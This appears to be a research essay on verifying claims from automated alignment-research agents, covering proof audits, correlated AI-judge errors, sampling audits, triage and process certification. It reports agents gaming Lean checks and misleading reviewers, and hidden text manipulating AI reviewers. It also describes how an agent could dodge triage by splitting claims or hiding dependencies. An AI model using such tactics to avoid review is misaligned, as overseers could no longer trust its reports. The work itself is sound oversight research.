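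AI can safely do many validation tasks, such as writing replication code or searching thousands of logs for suspicious runs, as long as something other than the AI decides whether the claim is true. Finding faults is especially safe to delegate, because a reviewer that reports a fault can usually supply evidence, such as a counterexample or a line of code, that a person or program can check. A report of no faults gives them nothing to check. A company can therefore rely on an untrusted model more safely to reject claims than to approve them, although false alarms would still take time to investigate.

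Few research agents have had an external check on their results while they work. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that ran in a closed loop, using their results to decide what to do next. Seven only reran experiments mechanically, and the developers of another claimed validation without an external check. Only the ninth had external validation in the loop, and it was built before language-model agents existed.

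### What each check has to trust

Researchers have measured error rates for several steps in validating a claim. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) audits proofs that Lean had accepted. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira collect results on automated verifiers, literature searches and human reviewers. The table combines these with figures from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the Purdue optimisation project and the code audit by Iversen and colleagues.

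| Step | What the check trusts | Measured errors | Independent evidence that could anchor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code | The saved files, software and hardware | Verifiers with execution logs caught nearly all planted failures | A fresh run on another machine |
| Checking proofs | Lean's core, the definitions and the wording of the statement | 19 of 44 compiled proofs in one test relied on an unproved assumption | Lean's list of axioms, and a person's reading of the statement |
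| Recomputing statistics | The raw data, the checking program and the choice of analysis | 81 of 269 certified bounds failed after agents repaired a faulty checker | A separately written program, and problems with known answers |
| Scoring held-out tests | The marking rule and the secrecy of the test | At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified's problems were faulty | Expert marking of a sample, and new test items |
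| Matching paper to code | A model's reading of both | Experts called 1.7% of 120 reported mismatches incorrect; the share missed is unknown | Mismatches that researchers plant |
| Searching prior work | The search method and the collection it covers | Models found under a tenth of the hard targets in one benchmark | Results that specialists know to be old |
| Interpreting results | A model's judgement | On short language tasks, nine AI judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed | Expert judgement, and predictions that later experiments can test |
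| Forming an overall safety assessment | All of the above, and a judgement of how the evidence fits together | Unknown, because nobody can safely observe all the outcomes | Assessments of models with a deliberately built-in flaw |

These figures measure different things, so they aren't a ranking of the steps by reliability. But a fixed program can decide the result in the first four steps, while the last four need a reader. Even the fixed programs depend on earlier judgements. In the invented sycophancy example, a program can easily recompute that the model gave way in 15 of 100 conversations. But if an AI judge decided which conversations counted as giving way, the recomputed total would include that judge's mistakes.

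### What a Lean proof leaves open

Vamshi and Yang tested three small proof-writing models on four benchmarks. They had no reason to trust the models, so their audit shows how a mechanical check can fail and how to repair it.

A prover can insert a placeholder called "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a statement without proof. Evaluators usually compile each proof and search its text for that word. Because of a known bug, some proofs depended on the placeholder without containing the word. Vamshi and Yang therefore had Lean list the axioms behind every compiled proof, which exposed the dependence.

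All the bad proofs came from one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems. With a search method and 128 attempts per problem, it seemed to solve 44 problems, but the audit rejected 19 of the proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 36 with the same method and all of its proofs passed, so a laboratory that skipped the audit would have picked the wrong prover.

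When DeepSeek's model wrote whole proofs without the search method, raising the number of attempts from 32 to 128 per problem increased the valid solutions from 9 to 10 and the invalid ones from 4 to 8. These are small numbers from single runs, but they are consistent with the general risk that searching harder against a faulty check produces more wrong answers that pass it. In this case the check was easy to repair without circularity, because Lean's own record of the proof contained the missing information.

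A shortcut in a definition changes what the statement means, and a list of axioms can't reveal it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in a 2026 research swarm studied by Paglieri and colleagues, agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by using such shortcuts. For example, an agent asked to prove that a monitor catches every deceptive message could define "deceptive message" so that no message qualifies. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show whether the monitor works.

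People can make the same kind of mistake when they write the statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) used automated checkers on five popular Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 findings. Machines could certify 398 of these as real defects, such as false statements, unsound axioms and theorems that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions. Results on corrected subsets of the problems showed that the defects had raised some provers' scores and lowered others.

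Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that this usually takes much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter. They suggest letting agents make these comparisons too and rechecking a random sample.

For alignment, the greater limit is that few important claims are theorems. Lean could verify that a monitor's error rate stays below 1% under certain assumptions about the model it watches, but not that a production model meets them.

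### Checks that need a reader

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the automated verifiers Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested caught fewer planted mismatches between a paper and its code than execution failures. This may be because a program's log usually shows when it crashes or omits a step, while finding a mismatch requires a checker to understand both the paper and the code and decide whether a difference matters.

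Searches of prior work are also much better at showing that a result is old than that it is new. If a search finds the same theorem in a 1998 paper, anyone can read the paper and confirm that the result is old, but a search that finds nothing may have missed an earlier source. Porto's 2026 tool for screening mathematical results, for example, found nothing when the earlier source was outside the collections it searched. The ten novelty-scoring systems that Liu and Zhai tested recognised copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims whose parts were scattered across several papers.

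Checking that a cited paper exists is much easier. An audit of 1,814 references in 49 of ScientistTwo's papers found none that the system had invented. This doesn't show whether the cited papers support the claims, or whether the system overlooked a more relevant one.

Checking interpretation is even harder to automate. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which agents reviewed student data analysis projects. The agents reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In other experiments, models rated their own outputs more favourably than others', and text hidden in a submission could manipulate an AI reviewer. A company can remove hidden text before review, but a model's preference for work like its own is harder to remove.

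### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

The obvious remedy for one unreliable judge is a panel, but its value depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Give each judge a 1 for a wrong answer and a 0 for a right one, and let s² be the variance of these scores. If n judges make independent errors, the variance of their average is s²/n. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, it is:

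(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

A smaller independent panel would have the same variance. Its size is the number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of replies, asking which reply in each pair was better. The correct answers were known, and r was 0.44. The nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/r. Finding judges with less similar errors would help much more:

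| Judges | Effective votes if r = 0.44 | Effective votes if r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The panel's majority was wrong on 7.3% of the pairs. If the judges had had the same individual abilities but made independent errors, their majority would have been wrong on about 0.5%. The best single judge was wrong on 4.5%, but Kohli could identify it only because the answers were known.

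On another task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a laboratory to treat a unanimous vote as near-certain proof.

These were short classification tasks, and the judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were older than the best models of late 2026. Nobody should assume that r is 0.44 for reviews of alignment research. But the calculation shows what would follow if it were. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. Two independent reviewers would both miss 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.44, they would both miss:

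0.2² + 0.44 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 11%

The second reviewer would still catch almost half of what the first one missed, so it would be worth having, but a laboratory that assumed independence would overestimate its value.

### Three ways to make AI review more trustworthy

#### Models from other developers

A model from another developer is less likely to share a peculiar fault of one company's training, and may be less likely to favour that company's outputs. But Kohli found that having different developers was a poor predictor of whether two judges made different errors. In the sentence task, the average correlation was 0.39 for judges from different developers and 0.44 for those from the same one. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Limiting the panel to the best judge from each developer reduced it to 1.93 effective votes.

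Vamshi and Yang's proof experiments also gave mixed results. One model wrote proofs while a critic scored its intermediate steps. With the same model in both roles, the system solved 84.2% of the problems in one benchmark. A critic from a second developer raised this to 86.1%, but a critic from a third lowered it to 82.7%.

A laboratory should measure how correlated its reviewers' errors are before treating the reviewers as independent. Combining different kinds of checks, such as a rerun, a statistical test and an expert's reading, may help more than adding another language model with the same instructions.

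#### Planted errors

A company can use planted errors to measure how good a reviewer is without having to trust it. Researchers insert known flaws into some reports, mix in sound reports to measure false alarms, and count how many of the flaws the reviewer catches. The reviewer could even be a copy of the model that wrote the research, since the researchers already know where the flaws are.

The results also give an estimate of how many real errors remain. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors and finds 45 real ones, there were probably about 45 / 0.9 = 50 real errors, of which it missed five. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find and the reviewer catches only 45% of them, there were about 100, and it missed 55.

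People can only plant errors that they can think of. Tests could be more realistic if they used old mistakes that went unnoticed for years, such as the gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma. But a recent model may have read about the correction during training, and would then recall the answer instead of finding the flaw. A capable model might also recognise a test and work harder on it than on ordinary reviews. A laboratory should therefore keep its planted errors secret, replace them often and make them look like ordinary work.

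#### Human audits

In a human audit, experts recheck a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted. Unlike planted errors, the audit tests the reviewers on mistakes that agents actually make. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend publishing the resulting error rate and repeating the audit whenever the models change. The number of claims to sample depends on the error rate a company will tolerate.

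An audit can find only errors that experts can recognise. If the agents have learned to avoid every mistake people notice, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, an audit may find no errors even though many remain. Audits are therefore good evidence for claims that experts can settle with enough time, but weaker evidence where people make systematic errors of judgement.

### How well do human reviewers do?

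AI reviewers only need to improve on the human peer review they would replace. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little. Reviewers of the same manuscript also agree only weakly about its quality.

Comparing this with the verifiers' near-perfect score on execution failures would still be unfair. Most of the human trials took place between 1998 and 2008 at medical journals, where reviewers read a manuscript without rerunning anything. The verifiers had execution logs and looked for faults that leave traces in them. To compare people and AI fairly, researchers would have to give both the same reports, tools and planted errors, and record how long each took and how many false alarms each raised.

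Weak agreement between people is also useful if it means they notice different things. Three reviewers who each find 30% of the errors would together find about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if their misses were independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, while nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But this comparison favours people because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 annotators, so any mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

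Evidence from actual research is mixed too. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention that human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review, but in the Purdue project, agents caught every error known so far. Neither case shows whether humans or AI are better overall at finding errors.

#### Three levels of trust

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose using measurements to decide how much human review each kind of result needs. They distinguish three levels of trust: mechanical checks such as proof checking and reruns, judgement by agents, and judgement by people. A field could stop requiring human judgement for a kind of result once audits showed that agents judged it no worse than people did. Human review would resume if a later audit showed that a new model judged worse than people.

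They acknowledge two advantages of human reviewers. People are more independent of an AI author than another AI is, and a person who approves bad work can lose their reputation. A company can partly make up for the lost independence by varying its AI reviewers. It can replace reputation with a measured record, which is better evidence of skill than an untested reputation. A person or an institution would still have to take responsibility for acting on the verdict.

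This scheme should work well for claims that replication or an expert can eventually settle. When there is no known right answer, Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing reviewers' verdicts with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated the result. For an overall safety assessment, the outcome that matters might be a disaster, so we can't wait for it before grading the reviewers. The best available substitute is to have agents assess models that researchers deliberately gave a hidden flaw, but these may differ from a model that became dangerous by accident.

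### Letting each generation validate the next

If people can't judge a very capable model directly, they might proceed in stages, with each generation of agents helping to assess the next. In the version Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first establish that an initial model, Agent 0, is not scheming. The hope is that each later model is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can still do the research needed to align it.

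This plan avoids circularity as long as trust passes only from older models to newer ones. It resembles a proof by induction, which needs a starting case and a rule for getting from each case to the next. People can examine the starting case, Agent 0, with ordinary experiments. The rule, that a safe agent will correctly judge whether its successor is safe, is harder to establish. An honest agent can still be wrong, particularly on fuzzy tasks for which people gave it flawed feedback.

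Small risks also add up over several generations. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance of approving a scheming model. Over ten generations, the chance of approving at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The damage could spread from there, because a scheming model would help assess its own successor. An extra check that caught half of these mistakes would lower the total to about 10%. But if the extra checker had the same blind spots as the first, it might catch none of these mistakes. During a fast takeoff, companies would have to go through the generations more quickly or accept larger jumps in capability between them. Moving more quickly would leave less time for each assessment, and larger jumps would make the assessor's job harder.

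Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make agents more reliable at judgements that people can't grade. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, but they would have to predict how well it carries over because they can't measure the result directly. Developers could also use scalable oversight, which helps people supervise hard work, for example by breaking it into parts they can judge or having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough, because none has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

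Bootstrapping is safer if some of the evidence at every stage comes from outside the chain. Lean's core can stay the same from one generation to the next, and researchers can test each new model on errors that no earlier model helped to write. If Agent 3 planted the errors and marked the answers, Agent 4 could get a perfect score while sharing all of Agent 3's blind spots. People would have to write enough of the test themselves to notice these blind spots, and this gets harder as the research moves beyond what they can understand.

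## Choosing which claims to check

A company will have more claims than it can check carefully, even with AI reviewers that have earned its trust, because people still have to write the tests and settle the disputes. It needs to check some claims at random to learn how often its agents are wrong, and it also needs to check the claims that would do the most damage if they were wrong. A random sample will miss most of those, and checking only those won't show how reliable the rest are.

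### Sampling audits

In a sampling audit, experts estimate the error rate of all claims from a random subset. Suppose that a share p of all claims is false. The chance that n randomly chosen claims are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the experts find no errors, the highest error rate they can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

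Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 claims without an error. If the experts find one error in 300 claims, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find three, it rises to about 2.6%.

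The sample doesn't have to grow with the backlog. If a sample of 300 claims turns up no errors, it supports the same upper bound on the error rate for 10,000 claims as for 10 million, so an audit can keep up with output that doubles every few months. This is a large advantage over replicating a fixed share of claims.

But careful checks are slow. Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed three working days per item. At that rate, checking 300 claims would take 900 working days, or about a year for four people. Checking 30,000 would occupy all of the roughly 600 researchers in Transformer's estimate for 150 working days. The company would also need a new audit whenever it changed the model behind its agents, which could happen every few weeks in a fast takeoff.

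A 1% bound also leaves room for many false claims. The agents in the worked example produce about 12,300 claims in a year, so up to about 123 of them could be false, and an audit can't show which ones.

#### Stratified and sequential samples

The overall error rate can be low even when one group of claims has a high error rate. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 claims concern training methods and 1,000 concern monitors meant to detect deception. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 claims about monitors. Even if all 30 were sound, the error rate among the 1,000 claims about monitors could be as high as 10%.

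In a stratified sample, the auditor decides in advance how many claims to draw from each group. If the auditor drew 150 from each and all were sound, the bound for monitors would fall to 2% and the bound for training methods would rise from about 1.1% to 2%. That is probably a good trade if the monitors matter more.

The auditor then has to weight each group by its share of all claims. If 3 of the 150 claims about training methods are false (2%) and 15 of the 150 about monitors are (10%), the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Without the weights, 18 errors in 300 would give 6%.

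Sequential sampling saves work by letting the auditor stop early. Suppose the company would accept an error rate of 1% but not one of 5%. A sound claim is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, times as likely at the lower rate, and a false one is 5 times as likely at the higher rate. The auditor combines these factors into a running likelihood ratio and stops when it favours either rate by 19 to 1, which keeps the risk of each kind of wrong verdict to about 5%.

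The batch passes if the first 72 claims checked are all sound, and each false claim means it needs about 39 more sound ones. If two of the first eight claims are false, the batch fails immediately. A batch with a 1% error rate would need about 110 checks on average, and one with a 20% error rate would need about a dozen. A fixed-size sample would need about 180 checks to give the same assurance.

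The auditor must choose the stopping rule before starting. Suppose a company demands 300 sound claims in a row but restarts the count after each error. Its agents will eventually get a clean run whatever their error rate, and the company could then report that run as if it were the only audit.

#### Errors the auditor can't see

The rule of three holds only if the auditor recognises every false claim in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share c of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × c). For example, if an auditor who catches 20% of errors finds none in a sample of 300, this shows only that the error rate is below about 5%.

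If the auditor misses the same errors as the author, c is close to zero and the audit shows almost nothing. Suppose that 10% of claims are false, but so subtly that the auditor recognises only one in 20 of them. More than a fifth of audits of 300 claims would then find no errors, and the auditor, applying the ordinary rule, would report an error rate below 1%. Checking more claims would only give a more precise estimate of the rate of errors that the auditor can see. The company needs a separate measurement of c, for example from planted errors, and a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the author's.

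### What a check is worth

An audit treats all claims in a group alike, but some matter far more than others. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve because somebody made a check, before subtracting the cost of the check. For a claim that a company would otherwise rely on, it is roughly:

value of a check = chance the claim is wrong × chance the check finds out × loss avoided

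The company can use this for triage, which means sorting claims by how much they need checking. Here are two invented cases, with losses in thousands of dollars:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Chance the check finds out | Loss avoided | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision to deploy a model | 5% | 80% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Nobody uses it | 40% | 80% | 5 | 1.6 |

The second claim is eight times as likely to be wrong, but checking the first is worth 25 times as much ($40,000 compared with $1,600). A three-day review at $150 an hour costs $3,600, so the company should review only the first claim.

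A cheaper check may still make sense for the second claim. An agent's attempt to reimplement a paper cost Salunkhe and colleagues about $12. Even if such an attempt caught only 10% of errors, it would be worth 0.4 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $200, before the cost of looking into false alarms. Triage can therefore help the company decide which claims to check and how thoroughly.

The same calculation shows when to stop reviewing a claim. If the first claim passes its review, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 1%, and a second, independent review is worth about $8,300. If it passes that too, a third would be worth about $1,700, which is less than it costs. If the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first, even the second review may not be worthwhile.

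The loss should include damage to later claims that depend on this one. It should also reflect what the company would do with the result of the check. If the company has already released the model and can't withdraw it, the check may not prevent any loss.

The inputs are usually guesses. A company may not know whether the chance of error is 2% or 10%, or how much a dangerous release would cost. If one claim's value is 25 times another's, a fivefold mistake in either estimate wouldn't change their ranking, but such estimates can't reliably rank claims whose values are close.

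### Replication value in psychology

Psychologists also have many more findings than they can replicate. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines the replication value of a claim as the value of knowing whether it is true, multiplied by the uncertainty about it. Uncertainty runs from 0, when people are sure the claim is true or sure it is false, to 1, when they think both are equally likely.

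This product is the most that a replication could add, because it assumes the replication would remove all doubt. A real study removes only some of it, so researchers should also consider how informative the study would be and what it would cost. For example, repeating a badly designed experiment may leave an important claim as uncertain as before.

Under this definition, the most doubtful claims are not always the most useful to check. A sensible company won't rely on a claim that is 95% likely to be false anyway. For the two invented claims, one of the uncertainty measures Isager and colleagues suggest gives 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Multiplying these by the losses gives 100 and 4, the same ratio of 25 to 1.

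Replicators already seem to choose studies this way. Isager and colleagues report a review of 85 replication reports, 68 of which explained why the study was chosen. Of these, 52 mentioned the value of the topic, 51 mentioned uncertainty, and only four mentioned low cost or feasibility.

To rank thousands of studies, one needs numbers that are easy to find. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, propose:

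replication value = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1/√(sample size)

The formula uses citations per year as a proxy for value and treats a small sample as a sign of high uncertainty. Researchers would use it to shortlist papers, then study those in depth before choosing which to check.

In a reply to commentaries, Isager and colleagues discuss two papers published in 2015. One had 303 citations and 33 observations, and the other had 123 citations and 213 participants. The formula scores the first about six times as high because its small sample leaves the size of its effect uncertain. But a statistical test left little doubt that this effect existed, while the second paper's result was barely significant. An alignment researcher would face the same choice between checking whether a method works at all and checking how well it works.

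There is little evidence that the formula picks the right studies. The median score was 1.01 for 167 studies that researchers had replicated and 0.22 for 4,071 comparison studies. The formula therefore roughly agrees with researchers' choices, but this doesn't show that those choices were good. In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, Bekkers (2025) proposes replacing citations and sample size with measures of societal impact and of how severely the original study tested its claim.

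Citations would be of little use for choosing which of the agents' claims to check, because a claim made an hour ago won't have been cited yet. A company with good records could instead count how many decisions and later claims rely on each claim, and update the count immediately.

### Checking before or after publication

In 2020, Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer simulated two policies for when researchers should replicate findings. Under the first, researchers replicated every positive finding before publishing it. Under the second, they published immediately, and the community replicated only the findings that attracted interest, usually those whose citations would put them in about the top tenth.

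Each simulated community began with 100 experiments in a field where 9% of the possible effects were real. In the main version, an experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of positive findings was:

0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 91 = 11.75

About 39% of these would be false. Both policies produced about the same number of true and interesting discoveries, but replicating first took about ten more experiments, or roughly 10% of the total effort. When a good theory guided the research, replicating first took nearly 40% more effort, because there were more positive findings to replicate. The advantage of publishing first remained even when questionable research practices raised the false-alarm rate to 20%.

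Lewandowsky explains in *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less* that the result follows from one crucial assumption, that scientists are more interested in some published findings than others. Replicating a finding that nobody cares about wastes effort. Replication Index's *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020) calls the conclusion surprising for a field like social psychology, where only a quarter of published findings replicated. The simulated field was healthier, since about 61% of its findings were true before anyone replicated them.

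The assumption of uneven interest fits Chen and colleagues' experiment well, because they needed only ten of their 1,601 methods for further tests. But the simulation counts the resources used for experiments and leaves out the harm done when people use a false finding before anyone replicates it.

#### When use follows within hours

A rough calculation can include that harm. Suppose exactly a tenth of the findings attract interest. Replicating everything first then takes about 10.6 extra experiments and catches about 0.46 false findings that others would have used. That is about 23 extra experiments for each false finding caught, so replicating first saves experiments overall if early use of a false finding wastes more than about 23.

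Human researchers might take years to do that many follow-up experiments. One of Chen and colleagues' teams of agents scored about three methods an hour, so it could do them in eight hours. The better policy therefore depends on how long a replication takes. If it takes 30 minutes, a team will waste one or two experiments before the result arrives, so publishing first still makes sense. If it takes three days, the team could waste more than 200.

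A third option is to replicate a claim when an agent first wants to build on it. Agents could read the claim immediately, but they couldn't rely on it until it had been replicated. The company would still avoid replicating claims that nobody wants to build on, and no agent would use a false claim in the meantime. However, agents would have to wait for slow replications, and if they wanted to build on almost every claim, the company would have to replicate nearly all of them.

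Lewandowsky and Oberauer proposed something similar for journals. A new finding would appear provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citing it or covering it in the media. A successful replication would make the publication permanent, while a failed one would replace it with a record of the failure (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025, *How can we make sound replication decisions?*). An AI company could enforce such an embargo on its own agents.

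If a mistake in a claim could cause serious harm, the claim should be checked without waiting for other researchers to take an interest in it. Davis-Stober and colleagues give the example of a vaccine for billions of people, which would need accurate and consistent trial results before mass production. A claim that a model is safe to release should be checked for the same reason.

### How producers can exploit triage

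A triage rule works less well once the people or agents it applies to know it. Isager and colleagues warn that researchers who wanted funding for a particular replication could raise the original study's score by linking to it from blogs or by trying to influence a prediction market. Critics of the later formula point out that people can buy citations. Isager and colleagues reply that researchers can remove suspicious cases when they examine the shortlist.

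That protects against scores that are too high, but an agent trying to avoid scrutiny would want a low score, because claims with low scores never reach the shortlist. Suppose the company reviews a claim only if the review is worth more than $3,600. Reviewing the claim behind the deployment decision, which has $1 million at stake, is worth far more than that. But the agent might divide the claim into 20 smaller ones, each of which appears to have $50,000 at stake. At the same 5% chance of error, reviewing each one would be worth only $2,000, so the company would review none of them. The agent could also lower a claim's score by overstating its confidence in the claim or by not recording that a decision relies on it.

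This can happen without any plan to deceive. If developers reward agents for claims that reviewers don't reject, training will favour whatever habits lead to fewer reviews. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents went further and misled their reviewer.

A company can make the rule harder to exploit by working out the stakes from its own records instead of the agent's description, and by scoring groups of related claims together. Keeping the exact formula secret may help for a while, but agents that submit thousands of claims could learn which kinds get reviewed.

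Random checks are harder to evade because any claim could be selected. The company should choose which claims to check only after the agents have submitted them and can no longer change them. If it checks 5% of claims and catches 80% of the cheating in those, each dishonest claim has a 4% chance of being caught. An agent that cheats 50 times has an 87% chance of being caught at least once. For a single claim, the penalty would have to be at least 25 times the gain from cheating to make honesty the better choice. The company should also keep some audit results out of training so the audit remains an independent test.

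### Combining the two methods

Triage and auditing require different samples. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide for researchers who plan replications, notes that projects that assess a whole field's reliability decide to replicate before they select specific studies. For such projects, Isager and colleagues say that choosing studies by replication value would introduce selection bias. A laboratory that checked only its most doubtful claims, for example, would overestimate its error rate.

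It can avoid this by giving every claim a known chance of a check. Suppose the backlog contains 7,000 claims. The laboratory checks all of the 200 most valuable ones and a random 3% of the other 6,800, which comes to 404 checks. It finds 20 errors in the first group and four in the second. Each claim in the random sample represents about 33 others like it, so the estimated number of false claims is:

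20 + 4 × (6,800/204) ≈ 153

This is 2.2% of the backlog, whereas dividing the 24 errors by the 404 checks would have given 5.9%. The estimate is still imprecise because it depends on only four errors in the random sample. The second group could plausibly contain between about 35 and 340 false claims.

The laboratory can also use the random sample to correct its triage. Suppose it had assumed that 0.5% of the claims in the second group were false. The audit suggests about 2%, so checking each claim is worth about four times as much as the laboratory had thought. For a claim with $300,000 at stake, the value of a check that catches 80% of errors rises from $1,200 to $4,800, more than the cost of a three-day review.

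## Certifying the research process instead of each result

Even a good audit leaves most claims unchecked, and a company learns the error rate only after its agents have produced the claims. Process certification means testing the procedure that produces the claims, then accepting its results without checking each one. If the procedure stays the same, testing it takes the same amount of work whether it later produces 1,000 claims or 100,000, so certification could in principle keep pace with any growth in output.

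Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation because it uses evidence about how someone produced a result, while output-focused evaluation examines the result itself. Most judgements need some of both. For example, a manager's code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose. That review is adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything. People often have such evidence about their colleagues, but it is harder to get about AI agents, so a reader who can judge a colleague's paper may not be able to judge the same paper if an agent wrote it.

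### Why drug makers certify their processes

Makers of injectable drugs have a similar problem, because they can't tell by inspection whether a product is sterile. They can put some units in a culture medium and see whether microbes grow. But the sample is small and no medium grows every microbe, so the test typically detects only major errors, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010). American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* quotes an example in which 0.1% of the units in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated. A test of 20 units would pass that batch 98% of the time.

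The industry association PDA requires a validated steam process to leave at most one unit in a million non-sterile. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about three million clean samples to show this by testing, and the test uses up every sample. FDA therefore relies mainly on evidence about the process, with sample tests as support.

Manufacturers can calculate a rate that is too low to observe. Suppose that each minute of steam kills 90% of the spores and that a vial starts with 100 of them. After eight minutes, the expected number of survivors is:

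100 × 0.1⁸ = 0.000001

Engineers can measure the kill rate in an experiment with many spores, where the survivors are easy to count, and extrapolate from there.

Since 1985, the FDA has let manufacturers release steam-sterilised drugs without a sterility test if records show that the critical settings stayed within validated limits. A monitor in each load confirms that the load went through the process. If a load misses a limit, the manufacturer can't use a clean sterility test to override the failure. This also saves time, since drugs otherwise sit in storage until the test results arrive, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Parametric Release*.

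Research has no equivalent of the kill rate, so it is more like aseptic processing, in which a factory sterilises the drug and its container separately and brings them together in a clean room. Nobody can calculate the contamination rate of this process, so factories run the whole process with a growth medium in place of the drug and count the units in which microbes grow. In the 1980s, the estimated rate was about one in 1,000. It has fallen a lot since machines replaced most of the people in the clean room, but American Pharmaceutical Review argues that nobody can prove an aseptically made drug sterile. A certificate for research agents would have the same weakness, because it would rest on an error rate measured in trial runs, and no physical law would let us extrapolate from that rate to rarer errors.

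#### Validation in three stages

One successful trial is not enough to validate a drug process. The current official guidance is FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which FDA still lists as final. It divides the work into three stages:

- **Process design:** the manufacturer finds out which variations in materials, equipment and settings affect the product.
- **Process qualification:** the usual staff run the full process at commercial scale. A written protocol sets the tests and acceptance criteria beforehand, and the manufacturer can't exclude awkward data without a documented scientific reason.
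- **Continued verification:** staff look for trends in the production data for as long as production lasts. A change to the process may require more design work or another qualification.

The FDA considers close control of the process essential when manufacturers can't readily measure the quality that matters or can't fully characterise the product. Both conditions apply to much alignment research.

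#### Tests with known answers

Clinical laboratories also have to show that they get the right answers. An approved programme sends them samples, usually three times a year, and grades their results, according to *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) from CMS, the US agency that oversees these laboratories. Federal rules (eCFR) set the pass mark at 80% for detecting mycobacteria, the group that causes tuberculosis. A laboratory that fails a round must look for errors in the patient results it issued during that period. After repeated failures, it may have to stop offering the test until it corrects the cause and passes two rounds in a row.

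Each round typically has only five samples per test, so a round detects only poor laboratories. A laboratory that gets 10% of samples wrong will get at least four out of five right 92% of the time, and one that gets 20% wrong will do so 74% of the time. An AI company can give its agents a much larger test.

### A certificate for automated alignment researchers

A company could adapt these practices in six steps:

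| Step | What the company does | Comparable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the process | Records the exact model, instructions, tools, review rules and computing budget | Written production procedures |
| Test it | Sets research tasks whose answers it already knows | Proficiency samples and trial runs with growth medium |
| Set a limit | Chooses an acceptable error rate before the test | Acceptance criteria in the protocol |
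| State the scope | Lists the kinds of claim that the certificate covers | Validated limits for each product |
| Monitor for drift | Mixes tasks with known answers into ordinary work | Continued verification |
| Recertify | Repeats the relevant tests after any change | Requalification |

The fixed process has to include everything that could affect the results, such as the frozen write-ups and code reviews in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their agents also read one another's results and kept a memory file of what they had tried, so their working conditions kept changing even though the model stayed the same. A company could start every job with the same memory, or make the test long enough for the memory to fill up.

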